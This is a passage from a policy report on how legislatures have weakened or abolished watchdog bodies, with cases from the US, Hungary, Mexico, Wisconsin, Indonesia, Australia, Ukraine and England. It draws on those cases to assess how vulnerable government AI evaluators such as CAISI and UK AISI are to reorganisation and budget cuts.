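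Much of the court's reasoning concerned whistleblowers rather than the office's leaders. The whistleblowers had come forward relying on the state's promise of protection, and the court found that the new reviews threatened their legal certainty and freedom of expression. An AI evaluator would have trouble making the same argument because few people have legal rights that depend on its continued existence.

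The suspension led parliament to repeal the law before the judges could rule on its constitutionality. The European Commission opened a case against Slovakia in late January 2026, and on 9 February the prosecutor-general, Maroš Žilinka, asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional, according to TASR's *Zilinka*. Parliament repealed the law on 17 March. Teraz.sk's *Poslanci zrušili zákon o zriadení úradu, ktorý mal nahradiť ÚOO* reports the governing parties' explanation that the law had never taken effect and that the Commission would not assess Slovakia's requests for money from the EU recovery plan until the law was repealed. Fico said the government still stood by the law and would discuss it later, according to Felvidék.ma's *Hatályon kívül helyezi a kormány a Bejelentővédelmi Hivatal átalakításáról szóló törvényt* (2026).

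The court closed the case on 6 May because there was no law left to review, and it did not decide whether parliament could end Dlugošová's term (*Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky PL. ÚS 19/2025-152*). Teraz.sk's *EK ukončila konanie proti SR po zrušení zmien v ochrane oznamovateľov* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had also dropped its case.

The old office was still working in October 2026. The interior minister, Matúš Šutaj Eštok, had just asked prosecutors to withdraw protection from a group of police whistleblowers because the criminal case they had reported on was over. According to 24hod.sk's *Ochrana oznamovateľa sa nemôže odobrať nezákonne, reaguje úrad na vyjadrenia Šutaja Eštoka* (2026), the office replied that in such cases protection normally continues by law for three years. Dlugošová's office won more than Jóri, Lorenzo or Baka did, but it did not win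 a precedent, and a future majority could try again with a slower procedure.

### How judges assess a reorganisation

Judges in these cases asked about the purpose of the reorganisation, the terms of the people in office and the independence of the successor body.

The legislature's purpose was decisive only in Baka's case, where the timeline was unusually clear. The Court of Justice did not consider Hungary's motives towards Jóri, and it accepted Spain's merger as a genuine reform. The South African judges accepted Parliament's stated reason for closing the Scorpions, although many South Africans suspected that the governing party wanted to protect its leaders. Courts are reluctant to accuse a legislature of bad faith, and its members may well have had several motives.

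A rule about terms is much easier to apply, because a judge can compare the dates of appointment and dismissal with the length of the term. A government that sincerely wants to reorganise can usually comply by waiting for the term to end or by giving the sitting official a post in the new body. Britain did the second without a court order. A 2025 law that replaces the Information Commissioner with a board makes the sitting commissioner its first chair for the rest of the term.

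But requiring legislatures to respect terms of office protects the official more than the institution. A legislature could let an evaluator's director serve a full five-year term while removing the evaluator's right to test unreleased models. A court would see the loss only if it compared the old and new bodies' powers, money and protection. The South African court made the fullest such comparison, but it required only "adequate" independence, which may be less than the old body had. A legislature can therefore sometimes weaken a strong watchdog lawfully, as long as it doesn't go below that minimum.

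None of the five cases was about a budget cut. EU law now requires governments to give data protection authorities adequate resources, but a judge would find it hard to decide how many testers an AI evaluator needs. A legislature would therefore be less likely to face a court case if it froze an evaluator's budget than if it abolished the evaluator.

The timing of a court's decision may matter as much as its reasoning. The Court of Justice ruled for Jóri after more than two years, with about five months of his term left, and for Lorenzo after three years. Baka waited almost four and a half years. Glenister won less than two years after the Hawks replaced the Scorpions, but by then the old unit's staff had dispersed. Only the Slovak court acted before the change took effect, and the original office survived only in that case. Suspending a law also has a drawback, because it lets judges delay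 a measure that an elected majority has passed and that may be valid.

### Why most AI evaluators could not bring these cases

Each challenger could invoke law that ranks above ordinary legislation. Jóri and Lorenzo had EU directives, Baka had the European Convention on Human Rights, and Glenister had a constitution that the judges read together with treaties. The Slovak opposition relied on both the Slovak constitution and EU law. Without such higher law, a court can check that the legislature followed procedure and respected individual rights, but it has no general reason to preserve an independent watchdog.

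No higher law requires CAISI or UK AISI to be independent, so the case law is less useful to them than to bodies that already have a protected role, such as data protection authorities and perhaps the national authorities covered by independence duties in the EU AI Act. An official dismissed from one of these bodies could cite *Commission v Hungary* with some confidence, but a private auditor could not, because it holds no public office with a protected term.

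*Glenister* offers a slightly stronger basis for protecting an AI evaluator, because the South African judges found a duty that the constitution did not spell out. A lawyer could similarly argue that a state must protect life, that dangerous AI models threaten it, and that protection therefore requires an independent evaluator. The treaty part of the argument would be weak. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires governments to have independent oversight of their compliance with it, but it does not require anyone to test frontier models before release. South Africa, by contrast, had ratified treaties that specifically addressed anti-corruption bodies. Few courts are likely to find a duty to maintain an independent AI evaluator until governments make a comparable commitment.

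## How have legislatures used reorganisation and budget cuts against watchdogs?

No legislature is known to have abolished an AI evaluator, so the evidence here comes from eight watchdogs in other fields, across six countries. Three of them, the US Office of Technology Assessment, Hungary's Fiscal Council and Mexico's CONEVAL, were expert advisers that could not force anyone to act, much like CAISI and UK AISI. The other five could investigate politicians or order governments to release documents, so politicians had more reason to fear them.

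### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to tell its committees about the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA produced about 750 reports and other studies in 23 years. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The law barred OTA from running laboratories, so it relied on outside experts and published research instead of doing its own tests. Congress capped its staff at 143, but about 200 people worked there, including contractors. Its budget was $22 million in fiscal 1995.

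Some Republicans had distrusted OTA since the 1980s, when it doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted". Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and promised to shrink government, including Congress. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reported that by March, Connie Mack, who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge of OTA's budget, intended to end its funding. Granger Morgan, a former OTA staff member, thought that OTA's small size was part of the problem because it got lost in the rush to cut.

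The House first voted to move OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million. Senate appropriators objected that this would harm the research service, whose methods were very different. A Senate attempt to save OTA failed 54 to 45, and House and Senate negotiators then dropped the transfer as well, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). Congress provided $3.6 million to wind OTA down, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

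Congress never repealed OTA's statute, so it could revive the office by appropriating money and appointing a new board. In 30 years it has not done so. The House approved $6 million for fiscal 2020, but the final law left it out. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), an article that favours revival, reports that a bill to modernise the office had 51 co-sponsors when first introduced, then 31, then 11. A surviving statute makes an evaluator easier to bring back, but it has helped OTA's supporters little.

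### Hungary's Fiscal Council

Hungary's parliament created the Fiscal Council in November 2008, during a financial rescue by the International Monetary Fund and the European Union. The council estimated what budgets and other bills would cost and checked them against new limits on public debt. It had its own economists and a legal right to government data, but it could not block a bill. Parliament elected its three members unanimously for nine-year terms. *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits, 2011) describes in detail what followed, though György Kopits chaired the council and was a party to the dispute.

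Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in 2010. That November, Hungary's Fiscal Council judged the medium-term forecasts in the government's budget bill to be grossly optimistic and criticised the bill for being unclear about pension assets that the state was taking over. A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding to a tiny fraction of its request. WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives the figures as 835 million forints requested (about $4 million) and 10 million proposed (about $49,000).

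The government went further and proposed disbanding the council's office, and parliament agreed in December 2010. The council lost its economists, and its three members lost their posts about seven years early. Their replacements were unpaid: the governor of the central bank, the president of the State Audit Office and a part-time chair.

*Credibility and Flexibility*, by the audit office president, László Domokos, describes the changes of 2010 and 2011 as strengthening the council's mandate. On paper this is partly right. The constitution that took effect in January 2012 forbids parliament to pass a budget without the council's consent, whereas the old council could only criticise. But by the time the new council received this veto, it had lost the economists who could have advised it on when to use it, and it is not known to have blocked a budget. An AI evaluator that had the power to stop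 a model's release but nobody to test the model would be in the same position.

### Mexico's social-policy evaluator

On 20 December 2024, Mexico published a constitutional amendment that abolished seven public bodies. The governing party, Morena, and its allies had gained the necessary majorities after that year's elections. One of the seven bodies, CONEVAL, measured poverty and evaluated social programmes. In July 2019, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's government had replaced CONEVAL's long-serving head, Gonzalo Hernández Licona, days after he publicly criticised the government's budget cuts. A 2014 amendment had promised CONEVAL constitutional autonomy, but Congress never put that promise into effect.

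The new amendment gave CONEVAL's work to INEGI, the national statistics institute. Reforma's *Aprueban 2 mil 260 mdp para extinción de autónomos* (2024) reported that CONEVAL had about 190 staff, about 80 of whom worked on the functions moving to INEGI. The lower house gave CONEVAL 288 million pesos for 2025, 30% less than in 2024, although CONEVAL had asked for that amount. In June 2025 the lower house voted 353 to 126 for the law that settled the details, according to 24 Horas (2025). INEGI took over on 17 July, as LatinNews' *Mexico's Inegi to measure poverty* (2025) reported.

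INEGI published its first poverty figures the following month. In *El Consorcio propone mantener la colaboración con INEGI* (2025), the Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia, a group of independent research centres, praised INEGI's technical skill but found that some indicators, such as access to health care and water, were not yet fully comparable with earlier years. INEGI is also constitutionally autonomous, which CONEVAL never was in practice, so poverty measurement now has more formal independence than before.

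The outlook for programme evaluation is worse. Lara Caballero (2026) argues in *La implementación de la evaluación en México* that the finance ministry has come to dominate evaluation, which increasingly serves to justify what the administration does. A merger can thus preserve an evaluator's measurement work while weakening its assessment of government policy. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent would be a successor body that kept publishing benchmark scores but stopped saying whether a model was safe to release.

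### Mexico's transparency institute

The same amendment abolished INAI, which decided appeals from people whose requests for government documents had been refused. INAI had been autonomous under the constitution since 2014, but that could not protect it from a majority able to amend the constitution.

Mexican politicians stopped the work of INAI, the country's transparency institute, before they abolished it. In 2023 President López Obrador vetoed new appointments and the Senate left the seats empty, so INAI had no quorum for 151 days and almost 6,000 appeals piled up. INAI asked for 1,097 million pesos for 2025, and the lower house approved 500 million. INAI closed in March 2025, when a new transparency law took effect.

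INAI's federal successor is Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), a unit of the anti-corruption ministry, so the government now decides appeals against its own refusals to release information. The new law also suspended all appeals for 90 days. In 2024, INAI took 23 days on average to decide a case, according to NotiPress. *El nuevo modelo de acceso a la información pública en México* (Salvatierra and Guevara, 2026) also finds some improvements, such as a longer list of information that public bodies must publish without a request.

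Mexican authorities have thrown out a larger share of applicants' complaints since the change. ARTICLE 19's *El rediseño y la judicialización del derecho de acceso a la información* (2026) compares the eight months before April 2025 with the eight months after. In the first period, the national transparency platform recorded 31,416 complaints, and the authorities threw out 2,311 (7%). In the second, it recorded 14,319, and they threw out 3,573 (25%). The number of requests for information also fell by more than a fifth.

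These figures cover authorities throughout the country, so they do not show the federal successor's own record, and the suspension distorts the second period. ARTICLE 19 is a free-expression group that has challenged the new law in court. The platform also gives a conflicting count of 24,677 requests with complaints in the second period, which would lower the dismissal rate to about 14%, still double the earlier rate.

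The share of requests that officials answered by declaring the information secret rose only from 0.35% to 0.39%, even though the law had added four new grounds for secrecy. So far, the clearest change is in how the authorities treat people who complain.

### Wisconsin's Government Accountability Board

Wisconsin created its Government Accountability Board in 2007, by nearly unanimous votes, after prosecutors had charged legislative leaders of both parties with misconduct. Six retired judges led the board, which had about 50 staff and enforced state election, ethics and campaign finance laws. The legislature gave it an open-ended budget for investigations, so nobody could stop an inquiry by refusing to fund it.

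In 2013 the board joined prosecutors investigating whether Governor Scott Walker's campaign had illegally coordinated with outside groups during a recall election. The state supreme court ended the investigation in July 2015, ruling four to two that the alleged coordination was not illegal. Groups under investigation had spent heavily to help elect some of the justices in the majority.

Walker signed a law to replace the board that December. Republican legislators said the board was biased and had abused its powers. State auditors had found in 2014 that it was years late with some routine work, such as checking whether people with felony convictions had voted.

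In mid-2016 an elections commission and an ethics commission took over the board's tasks between them. Each has six members, three from each party, and needs four votes to act, so neither can open an investigation without votes from both parties. Each received $25,000 a year for investigations and had to ask a legislative committee for more. Most of the board's staff moved to the commissions. In January 2018 the state senate refused to confirm the two commissions' administrators, both of whom had worked for the board.

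### Indonesia's anti-corruption commission

Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission, the KPK, began work in 2003 with the power to investigate, tap telephones and prosecute. It won nearly all its cases, including one in 2018 that sent the former speaker of parliament, Setya Novanto, to prison for 15 years.

Indonesia's parliament passed a new law on the Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) on 17 September 2019, less than two weeks after formally taking up the bill and just before its term ended. The law made the KPK part of the executive branch and turned its staff into civil servants. It also set up a supervisory board that had to approve wiretaps, searches and seizures. Students protested in many cities, and several people died. President Joko Widodo did not sign the law, but it took effect automatically after 30 days.

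To become civil servants, the staff had to take a test that included questions about their political and religious views. More than 1,300 took it and 75 failed, among them some of the best-known investigators. The KPK dismissed 57 people at the end of September 2021, although Indonesia's ombudsman had found serious faults in how officials ran the test. The commission's new leaders made the dismissals, but parliament's law gave them the opportunity.

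Surprise arrests, the KPK's best-known method, fell from 30 in 2018 and 21 in 2019 to seven in 2020 and six in 2021. The pandemic probably explains some of the fall, and the KPK still arrested two serving ministers in 2020. In May 2021 the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement for the supervisory board's approval, but left the KPK in the executive and its staff in the civil service. Surprise arrests still stayed well below their pre-2020 level in the next two years.

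### Australia's Information Commissioner

Australia set up the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner in 2010 with three commissioners, for information policy, freedom of information and privacy. People could ask it for a free review when the government refused to release documents. In May 2014, a conservative government that had taken office the previous year announced that it would abolish the office from January 2015, saving A$10.2 million over four years. No particular finding seems to have provoked the decision, and the government said it wanted simpler and smaller administration.

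The bill passed the lower house in October 2014, but the government lacked the votes in the Senate and never put it to a final vote there. The government had already budgeted as if abolition were certain. The office closed its Canberra premises in December 2014, and the Information Commissioner, John McMillan, worked from home. The Freedom of Information Commissioner left and had no permanent successor until 2022. By mid-2015 the Privacy Commissioner was doing all three jobs, under appointments lasting a few months each.

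In 2016 the bill lapsed and the government restored continuing funding. The office did not have three separate commissioners again until 2024, ten years after the announcement. The senators who blocked the bill preserved the office's legal powers, but they could not make the government fill posts or budget for the work. If Congress or Parliament saved only an AI evaluator's statute, the evaluator might also spend years with unfilled posts and without secure funding.

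### Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies

Ukraine created a bureau of anti-corruption detectives and a separate office of prosecutors in 2015, partly to meet conditions for foreign aid. In June 2025 the two bodies accused a serving deputy prime minister, Oleksiy Chernyshov, of corruption. On 21 July the security service and other agencies carried out about 70 searches targeting 15 to 20 of the bureau's employees, and arrested two officers. The agencies said that Russia had infiltrated the bureau.

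The next day parliament voted, with 263 members in favour, to let the prosecutor general give the detectives orders and take cases away from them. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law that evening. He argued that the law would remove Russian influence and get stalled cases moving.

Crowds gathered in Kyiv the same night, in the first large protests against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion. The European Union, which Ukraine depended on for money and goodwill, also objected. Zelensky sent parliament a new bill on 24 July. On 31 July, after the original law had been in force for about nine days, parliament voted 331 to 0 to restore the agencies' independence.

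The agencies still had their staff and case files, so they could return to work immediately. That November they revealed an alleged scheme to take about $100 million in kickbacks from contractors of the state nuclear company. Two ministers lost their jobs, and Zelensky's chief of staff resigned after detectives searched his home. It is hard to know whether the case would have survived under the July law, which would have let the prosecutor general take it over. Ukraine is the only one of the eight cases with a quick and nearly complete reversal. It is also the only one in which a foreign funder had so much influence, and an American evaluator could not count on having such a funder.

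### Did the stated reasons hold up?

Supporters of these changes mostly argued that the watchdogs cost too much, duplicated other work, were biased or had too much power. Some of these complaints were justified, but the remedy often did not match the complaint.

The savings were small. OTA's $22 million budget was less than one percent of Congress's budget, and Australia hoped to save about A$2.5 million a year. Hungary also cited savings, but closing the Fiscal Council's office saved only about $4 million. Kopits replied that Hungary could save more than €1 billion a year in interest if investors trusted it as much as they trusted its neighbours. That estimate covers credibility in general, however, and only an unknown part of it could be attributed to the council.

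Morena claimed much larger savings in Mexico, but the budget figures do not support its claim. It said that abolishing the autonomous bodies would save 100 billion pesos, according to Reacción Informativa's *Desaparición del INAI y órganos autónomos ahorrará 100 mmdp* (2024). The same article puts the total they had received since their creation at 32 billion pesos. Reforma's figures imply that all seven had a combined budget of about 4.6 billion pesos in 2024. At that rate, saving 100 billion would take almost 22 years, even if the successor bodies cost nothing.

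Duplication was the main argument against OTA. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, praised its staff but said other agencies "can do the same thing". If so, they should have filled the gap quickly, but the GAO didn't publish its first technology assessment until November 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had published 16 by April 2020. OTA had issued around 50 publications a year, though many were shorter than a full assessment.

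The GAO has since closed much of the gap. It set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019 and told Duffany that it had produced close to 40 assessments since then. The team still has no authorising statute, but a draft bill in the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would authorise it for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. Packard was therefore right that another agency could do this kind of work, but Congress took about 25 years to build up the replacement.

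In Mexico, CONEVAL's work overlapped with INEGI's because CONEVAL calculated poverty from INEGI's surveys. This overlap was useful in July 2016, when INEGI changed how it measured household income and its figures showed the income of poor Mexicans jumping by a third. CONEVAL said publicly that the changes were not credible, as El Universal's *Mexico poverty agency objects irregular official statistics* (2016) reported. Now that INEGI does both jobs, a similar objection would have to come from inside the institute or from outsiders with less access to the data. Merging AI evaluators would remove a similar check, because if CAISI and UK AISI test the same model, one can notice the other's mistakes.

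Simplicity is an even weaker argument for replacing INAI. Before the reform, Mexico had 33 transparency bodies, one federal and one for each state. Salvatierra and Guevara count more than 270 authorities now, because internal auditors in each branch of government took over the work.

Australia's government had a better case, because applicants could go first to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal, and one of those stages was arguably unnecessary. But it chose to remove the Commissioner stage, which was free, leaving applicants with a tribunal that charged more than A$800.

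The charge that OTA was biased is harder to assess. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in 1984 but thought that some of its staff wanted to discredit Reagan's missile shield. Experts at a government weapons laboratory also questioned the technical accuracy of OTA's first study of the shield. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director advised against withdrawing the study, although Heritage regarded them as hostile to missile defence. OTA's board had equal numbers from both parties, and Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who had served on it since 1987, defended OTA in 1995. The criticism that OTA was slow is more convincing. Some reports took 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes voted before they arrived.

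Some watchdogs had also gone too far, or had powers that needed limits. If the Wisconsin court's ruling was right, the state had pursued people for lawful conduct. The KPK could tap telephones without a court's permission and could not drop a case once it had named a suspect, so people could remain under suspicion for years. The 2019 law dealt with both problems, but it also moved the KPK into the executive branch and changed the employment status of its staff, which neither problem required.

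The complaint in Ukraine was that Russian agents had infiltrated the detective bureau. The obvious remedy would have been to vet its staff, but the law of 22 July instead gave a political appointee control over cases. The law that reversed it introduced regular lie-detector tests for employees with access to state secrets. Lie detectors are not very reliable, but the tests were aimed at the stated problem. A legislature worried about leaks from an AI evaluator could likewise tighten security clearances without taking away the evaluator's right to choose which models to test.

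### How typical are these cases?

David Lewis's finding that close to 60% of US agencies created since 1946 had disappeared by 1997 suggests that abolition is fairly ordinary. A rough calculation turns this into a yearly risk. Suppose that Congress and presidents created agencies at a steady pace over T = 51 years, and that every agency faced the same risk h of ending in any year. The share still alive at the end would be

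(1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT).

For that share to be 40%, h has to be about 4.4% a year. An agency would then have a little over a one in three chance of ending within ten years.

Herbert Kaufman's older study gives a much lower risk. Of the 175 agencies he found in 1923, 27 had gone by 1973, or about 0.3% a year. Kaufman followed established agencies, while Lewis looked at new ones. CAISI and UK AISI, both founded in 2023, are more like the agencies in Lewis's data. Their real risk could still be higher or lower, because most of those agencies were not watchdogs and many presumably ended for routine reasons such as finishing their work.

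OTA, the Hungarian council and the Australian office fit the link Lewis found with changes of party control, since a new majority or government acted against each within about a year. In the other five cases, those in power had been there for some time. Watchdogs may face a second danger that ordinary agencies do not, because the longer a government stays in office, the more there is to investigate.

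Counting terminations would miss half of these cases, because the KPK, the Fiscal Council, the Australian office and the Ukrainian agencies never formally ceased to exist. Nobody seems to have counted how often legislatures weaken watchdogs without abolishing them, so there is no comparable base rate for nullification.

The eight cases cannot be used to estimate that rate because they are famous, not randomly sampled. A watchdog that works for 40 years without a crisis does not become a case study, and neither does one whose budget stays frozen until its best people leave. Choosing other well-known examples, such as South Africa's Scorpions, would create the same problem. The sample may exaggerate how often legislatures attack watchdogs, and it probably overstates how often they do so openly.

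It also makes retaliation look more certain than it is. In most of these cases, an unwelcome finding or investigation came shortly before the change. But active watchdogs produce unwelcome findings so often that a reorganisation at almost any time would come soon after one. The KPK, for example, had been jailing politicians for about 15 years before parliament changed the law governing it. Retaliation is least likely in Australia and most plausible in Hungary, where the council had worked for nearly two years without any threat to its budget, then lost its funding within weeks of criticising the budget bill.

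The table sets the eight cases side by side. Budgets are annual unless it says otherwise.

| Body and task | What came before | Main reason given | Instrument | Staff and powers afterwards | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, United States: advice on technology | Doubts about missile defence; new majority in 1994 | Duplication, cost | Zero appropriation, 1995; budget had been $22 million | About 200 jobs gone; statute still in force | None; the GAO slowly took over similar work |
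| Fiscal Council, Hungary: budget analysis | Criticism of the 2011 budget bill | Cost | Budget cut from 835 million to 10 million forints and new law, 2010 | No economists; unpaid members; later a veto | No return of the old council |
| CONEVAL, Mexico: poverty and social policy | Head removed in 2019; government majority grew in 2024 | Cost, duplication | Constitutional amendment, 2024; merger, 2025; last budget 288 million pesos | About 80 of 190 staff worked on functions moving to INEGI | None |
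| INAI, Mexico: appeals over documents | No quorum for 151 days in 2023 | Cost, duplication | Same amendment; budget halved to 500 million pesos | Ministry unit decides federal appeals | None |
| Government Accountability Board, Wisconsin: elections and ethics | Investigation of the governor's campaign | Bias, overreach | Replacement by law, 2015 | Most of about 50 staff moved; party-balanced commissions with $25,000 each for investigations | None |
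| KPK, Indonesia: corruption | Convictions of senior politicians | Overreach | New law, 2019 | 57 staff dismissed in 2021; part of the executive | Partial: court removed one restriction in 2021 |
| Information Commissioner, Australia: document access and privacy | Change of government in 2013 | Cost, duplication | Stalled abolition bill and budget cuts from 2014; planned saving A$10.2 million over four years | Three commissioners became one; legal powers unchanged | Funding from 2016; three commissioners from 2024 |
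| Anti-corruption agencies, Ukraine: detectives and prosecutors | Charges against a deputy prime minister | Russian influence, stalled cases | New law, 22 July 2025 | Staff stayed; prosecutor general could take over cases | Nearly complete, 31 July 2025 |

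## Does oversight suffer after a cut, or from the threat of one?

English councils must publish audited accounts by a deadline each year, so anyone can count how many miss it. This makes England's Audit Commission a better case than most for studying what happens to oversight after a government abolishes a watchdog.

The commission appointed the auditors of councils, police forces and health bodies, and its own staff did most of the audits. In August 2010 Eric Pickles, the communities secretary, announced that the government would abolish it. In the announcement, *Eric Pickles to disband Audit Commission*, the government promised to save more than £50 million a year, maintain auditing standards and let councils choose their own auditors in a more competitive market. The commission handed its remaining in-house audits to private firms in 2012 and closed in March 2015. By then ministers expected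 to save £1.35 billion over ten years, according to the government's statement *Local audit*.

The Audit Commission had four successors. A company called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) hired auditors and set their fees, the National Audit Office wrote the rules for audits, the accounting regulator checked their quality, and the Cabinet Office took over its work on detecting fraud.

Little seemed to go wrong for a few years, and auditors finished 87% of councils' 2017/18 audits by the deadline. That share fell to 57% for 2018/19, 45% for 2019/20 and 9% for 2020/21. It was 1% for 2022/23, according to the Audit Reform Lab, a University of Sheffield research group that studied more than 300 councils. In June 2024, 68% of the 2022/23 audits were still unfinished. The backlog for all years had peaked at 918 audits in September 2023.

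The missing audits also affected national accounts. In November 2024 the head of the National Audit Office declined, for the first time, to give an opinion on the accounts of the whole British public sector, because so much reliable council data was missing.

The government cleared the backlog by setting deadlines for auditors to issue an opinion, even if they had not finished. An auditor who runs out of time can issue a disclaimed opinion, which means the auditor can't say whether the accounts are right. The local government minister, McGovern (2026), reported that auditors had published 91% of opinions on the 2024/25 accounts by the February 2026 deadline. But about 45% of local bodies received a disclaimed opinion, so the publication rate alone makes the system look closer to recovery than it was.

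Auditors can't quickly repair this damage because they need reliable figures for what a council owned and owed at the start of the year, which normally come from the previous year's audit. If nobody properly checked that year's accounts, the next auditor has to do extra work or issue another disclaimer. AI evaluators, by contrast, can test a new model without having tested the old one, but they would lose the comparison with earlier models that helps them tell whether a danger is growing.

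In April 2026 Parliament passed a law creating a Local Audit Office, which will appoint auditors, oversee their quality and coordinate the system. The government also wants to allow public bodies to do audits again. According to Eichler (2026), in *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*, the office had launched by 1 December, more than 16 years after Pickles announced the end of the old commission. It is still taking shape, and PSAA's *May 2026 update* (2026) gives April 2027 as the deadline for moving PSAA's staff to the new office. In June, McGovern (2026), in *Local Audit Office*, could not yet give the office's annual budget.

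### Was abolition to blame?

Several other changes coincided with the audit delays. The government made the audit deadline two months earlier for 2017/18. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, the accounting regulator pressed auditors to check property and pension valuations more thoroughly. Councils had cut their finance departments during austerity, and the pandemic disrupted everyone's work from 2020. In *Local audit reform*, the government attributes the delays to oversight being split among several organisations, a lack of auditor capacity and overly complex accounts.

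Abolition directly caused the split and may have partly caused the lack of capacity. The commission's last contracts with private firms covered audits up to 2017/18, so timeliness collapsed just as the contracts of its successor, PSAA, began. PSAA had cut the standard fees by 23% for 2018/19, which gave firms less reason to keep specialist staff at a time when each audit required more work.

Scotland and Wales went through the same pandemic under much the same accounting rules, but kept central public audit bodies. The Audit Reform Lab found that by June 2024 Scotland had completed 88% of its audits and Wales 91%, while England had completed 32%. In England, 59% of the 2021/22 audits ran more than a year late, compared with none in Scotland or Wales. The comparison is imperfect, because Scotland and Wales have far fewer councils and the Lab favours a return to public auditors. But the pandemic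 and the accounting rules can't explain much of a gap that size.

Abolishing the commission probably left England less able to cope with shocks that would have caused some delay anyway. Nobody can say how many of the late audits would have been on time if the commission had survived.

The savings also look less impressive than they did in 2015. Standard audit fees rose by 238% between 2022/23 and 2023/24, and the group attributes more than four fifths of the rise to higher basic prices rather than extra work. An audit director's hourly rate rose from £165 to £414, more than double the Scottish or Welsh rate. Councils may still have saved money overall, because they had paid low fees for years, but they got much less auditing.

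### What experiments show about auditing

Surprise arrests fell after Indonesia changed the law on its anti-corruption commission, and Mexican authorities dismissed more complaints after INAI closed. As with the English figures, other things changed at the same time, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the new law or the closure. Researchers can avoid this problem when audits are assigned at random.

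Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran such an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of projects. In randomly chosen villages, officials announced before construction began that auditors would certainly come. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. The missing money was the difference between this estimate and the village's official spending.

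Guaranteeing an audit reduced the missing share of spending from roughly 28% to 19%. Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where project leaders accounted for the money, but this had little effect on average. This suggests that public scrutiny may not replace professional auditors, although AI users and outside researchers may notice more about AI systems than villagers can about the depth of a road.

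Brazil's federal government used lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for their spending of federal funds. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. A past audit reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* gives the sample as 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013.

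Despite the similar numbers, the effects differ greatly in relative size. The Indonesian effect of eight percentage points is almost a third of the money that went missing from the roads, while the Brazilian effect is 8% of the corruption there. The studies also measured different things, because Olken's villages knew that auditors were coming, whereas the Brazilian municipalities had already been audited and faced only a small chance of another audit in any one lottery.

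Audits don't improve everything they examine. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied officials below the level of mayor in the same Brazilian programme. The only improvement they found in the short run was in management practices. It lasted four years and appeared only in very corrupt municipalities.

None of these researchers took audits away from places that had long had them. The simplest guess is that doing so would reverse the effect, so if a government that had audited every road went back to auditing 4% of them, about $8 million more might go missing from every $100 million it spent. The loss might not appear at once, though. Officials in Brazil behaved somewhat better after the auditors had left, perhaps because they remembered the audit or had seen colleagues in court. If the same happened after an abolition, legislators could look at the first year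 or two and conclude they had done no harm. England's auditors were still fairly punctual three years after the commission closed.

Much of the effect in Brazil also seems to depend on what can follow an audit, since voters can remove a corrupt mayor and prosecutors can bring charges. UK AISI and CAISI have no comparable penalties behind their findings, so they may achieve less than the Brazilian auditors did. If so, closing one would also do less harm to oversight.

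### The lawsuit against Dick Cheney

A legislature may be able to change what a watchdog does without cutting anything. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a White House energy task force, and two senior House Democrats, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, wanted to know whom it had met. The GAO, Congress's audit office, asked for the records and Cheney refused. In February 2002 the GAO's head, Comptroller General David Walker, sued. It was the first time in its 81 years that the agency had gone to court to get information from the executive branch.

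A federal judge dismissed the case on 9 December 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney*, the court held that the Comptroller General lacked standing, the right to bring the case. It did not decide whether Cheney had to hand over the records. On 7 February 2003 Walker announced that the agency would not appeal.

Twelve days later, the congressional newspaper The Hill reported in *GOP Threats Halt GAO Cheney Suit* that money had played a part. Unnamed sources described a meeting at which Ted Stevens, the Republican chairman of the Senate Appropriations Committee, "unambiguously" pressed Walker to drop the suit or face cuts to the agency's $440 million budget. Walker confirmed the meeting but denied that Stevens had threatened cuts or even mentioned appropriations. He did say that several other legislators had threatened the budget over the past year, and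 that the threat was among the factors that tipped his decision.

Walker's admission is better evidence than the anonymous account of Stevens, because it was against his own interest. But it does not prove that he would otherwise have appealed. In its official explanation, GAO (2003) said that the ruling was wrong, but that an appeal would take years, private groups were suing for much of the same information, and the decision did not affect its audit rights. An appeal could also have set a worse precedent. And the Democratic committee chairs who had supported the suit had lost their posts when Republicans took over the Senate in January.

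The official explanation did not mention threats to the budget. Without the newspaper story, an outsider would have seen an agency make a defensible legal decision and keep its funding.

The agency kept its legal power to sue, but the retreat also made it less likely to use that power when one party controlled the government. According to the Congressional Record, Walker said the agency would want a statement of support from at least one full committee with jurisdiction before any future lawsuit for records. Since the majority party controls committees, the agency would have trouble suing a president whose party held both chambers.

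### Half the budget for fiscal 2026

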